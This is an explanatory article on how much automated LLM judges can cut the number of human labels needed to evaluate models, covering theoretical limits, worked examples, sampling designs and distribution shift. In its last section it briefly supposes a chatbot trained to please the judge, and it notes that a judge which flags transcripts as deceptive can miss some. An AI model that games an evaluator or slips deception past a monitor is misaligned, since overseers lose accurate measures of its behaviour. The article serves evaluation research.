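Developers most want help from a judge when a new model is too good for most people to evaluate quickly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge is of limited use in this situation. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

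In this set-up, each output is either right or wrong, or safe or unsafe, and the judge gives one of two verdicts. The human labels are correct and come from a random sample. The judge can label as many other outputs as the researcher likes.

Without human labels, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, while model B gets the same 80 and 10 others right. If the judge grades both models against its own answers, then on the other 20 questions it marks their right answers wrong and their wrong answers right. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 90, although model B answered more questions correctly.

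Human labels can correct an automated judge's ratings, but the judge adds little to those labels. Suppose the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. Right answers that the judge marks right count towards both the judge's accuracy and the model's. The judge's other correct verdicts are wrong answers it marks wrong, and the model's other right answers are those the judge marks wrong. The first group can't be larger than the second, so at most half of the answers the judge marks wrong are actually wrong.

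For two yes-or-no variables, the squared correlation is:

r² = [P(wrong | marked wrong) − P(wrong | marked right)] × [P(marked wrong | wrong) − P(marked wrong | right)]

The first bracket is at most ½ and the second is at most 1. For any judge better than chance, r² is therefore at most ½, and 1 / (1 − r²) is at most 2.

The saving is usually smaller in practice. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge gives the right verdict on 850 of the answers. The judge labels 210 answers as wrong, but only 80 of them are. The squared correlation (r²) between its verdicts and the correct ones is then about 0.23, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about as precise an estimate as 130 human labels alone. In experiments with MMLU questions and MT-Bench conversations, Dorner and colleagues rarely found that a judge more than doubled the effective number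 of human labels, and this happened only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

The limit doesn't apply if the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates, which can be true even when evaluating a leading model if the judge has a reference solution or can run the code. It also applies only to estimating an average, not to searching for examples of bad behaviour. And halving the number of labels saves a lot of time if each one takes an expert an hour.

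Even when the theorem's condition doesn't hold, an automated judge of paired comparisons may save few human ratings. If both chatbots win half the time and the judge errs equally often in each direction, the correlation r between its votes and human votes is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The 85% agreement from MT-Bench gives a correlation of 0.7, so 100 human votes combined with many automated ones are as precise as 196 human votes alone. For the most closely matched chatbots, GPT-4's agreement rate was about 70%, which lowers the equivalent number to 119.

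### What 5,000 judge labels added

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, measured the benefit on systems that search for documents and then have a language model answer from them. They counted the model as successful if it answered correctly when the search had found the right documents and declined to answer when it hadn't. For one system, they started with 200 fully labelled examples and added 5,000 that only GPT-4o-mini had labelled. The 95% interval for the success rate narrowed from 0.094 to 0.080, and the average error barely changed.

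The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so narrowing it from 0.094 to 0.080 is what we would expect from having (0.094 / 0.080)² = 1.38 times as many. Adding the 5,000 judge labels therefore narrowed the interval about as much as adding 75 reliable ones would have. For the share of answers that were correct, the interval narrowed from 0.125 to 0.115, equivalent to adding about 35 reliable labels.

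The judge approved 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones, and only about 30% of all answers were correct. Its verdicts therefore correlated only about 0.42 with the correct labels. The formulas above predict that the 200 labels would be worth about 240, close to the 235 observed, although von Däniken and colleagues used a different statistical method. If the judge had approved only 5% of the wrong answers, the 200 labels would have been worth about 600.

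GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a current one would probably do better. The study may also have underrated it, because the "human" labels came from the benchmark's reference answers. An answer had to match the reference exactly, so some of the 43% may have been correct but worded differently.

### Choosing how many items people rate, and which ones

The number of human ratings saved depends on the judge, so a researcher should estimate it before hiring raters. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats this as a two-stage design in which the judge scores every item and people then rate a random subset. Suppose a researcher wants the precision that 200 human ratings alone would give, and the judge's scores explain 70% of the variance in human ones (a correlation of 0.84). By Kim's formula, people need to rate 93 items if the judge scores 400, and 65 if it scores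 2,000. People must rate at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 items, however many the judge scores.

The saving will be smaller if a pilot study overestimates how well the judge's scores predict human ratings. If the judge's scores explain only 50% of the variance in human ratings, the 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge scores have the precision of about 126 human ratings instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a cautious estimate.

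People can also rate a larger share of the items where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.86, depending on the quality they were rating. The estimate stays unbiased if the researcher sets each item's chance of selection in advance and divides the gap between its human and judge scores by that chance. If people rate one in ten items of one kind and one in five of another, each gap counts ten times for the first kind and five times for the second.

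In one of Kim's examples, the judge explains 80% of the variance on 500 easier items and 30% on 500 harder ones. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings then takes at least 94 ratings, 33 of the easier items and 61 of the harder ones. Rating both kinds at the same rate would take about 101. The saving over equal rates reached 12.9% in Kim's most favourable example, where the judge explained 80% of the variance on one kind of item and 10% on the other. With 60% and 30%, it was barely 2%. A bad allocation makes a much larger difference. In the first example, rating 150 of the easier items and 45 of the harder ones takes 195 ratings to reach the same precision as the 94.

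Every item must have some chance of being selected for human rating. If people rate only the transcripts that an automated judge flags as deceptive, no formula can correct for the deception the judge missed.

### What random sampling cannot repair

The estimator's guarantee covers only the outputs that the sample was drawn from. Suppose the developer in the earlier example retrains the chatbot, and its answers become longer. The judge's average rises from 74 to 80, but it now overrates the answers by 16 points instead of 11. Subtracting the old gap gives an estimate of 69, but people would give an average of 64. Reusing the old human ratings makes the improvement look like 6 points instead of 1.

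A new random sample of human ratings would remove this error, even if the developer had trained the chatbot to please the judge. The judge would probably predict human ratings less well after such training, so the estimate would be less precise but still unbiased. Comparing chatbots also requires human ratings of a sample from each, because the judge may overrate one by 5 points and another by 15. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to adjust for some kinds of change without new ratings, but only if the relation between the outputs and the human ratings stays the same or changes in a known way.

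Sampling also can't make up for asking raters the wrong question. The estimator predicts the average rating that the same kind of raters would give if they answered the same question about every item. If they rate how attractive restored photographs look, more ratings will narrow the interval around the average attractiveness but won't show how accurate the restorations are.
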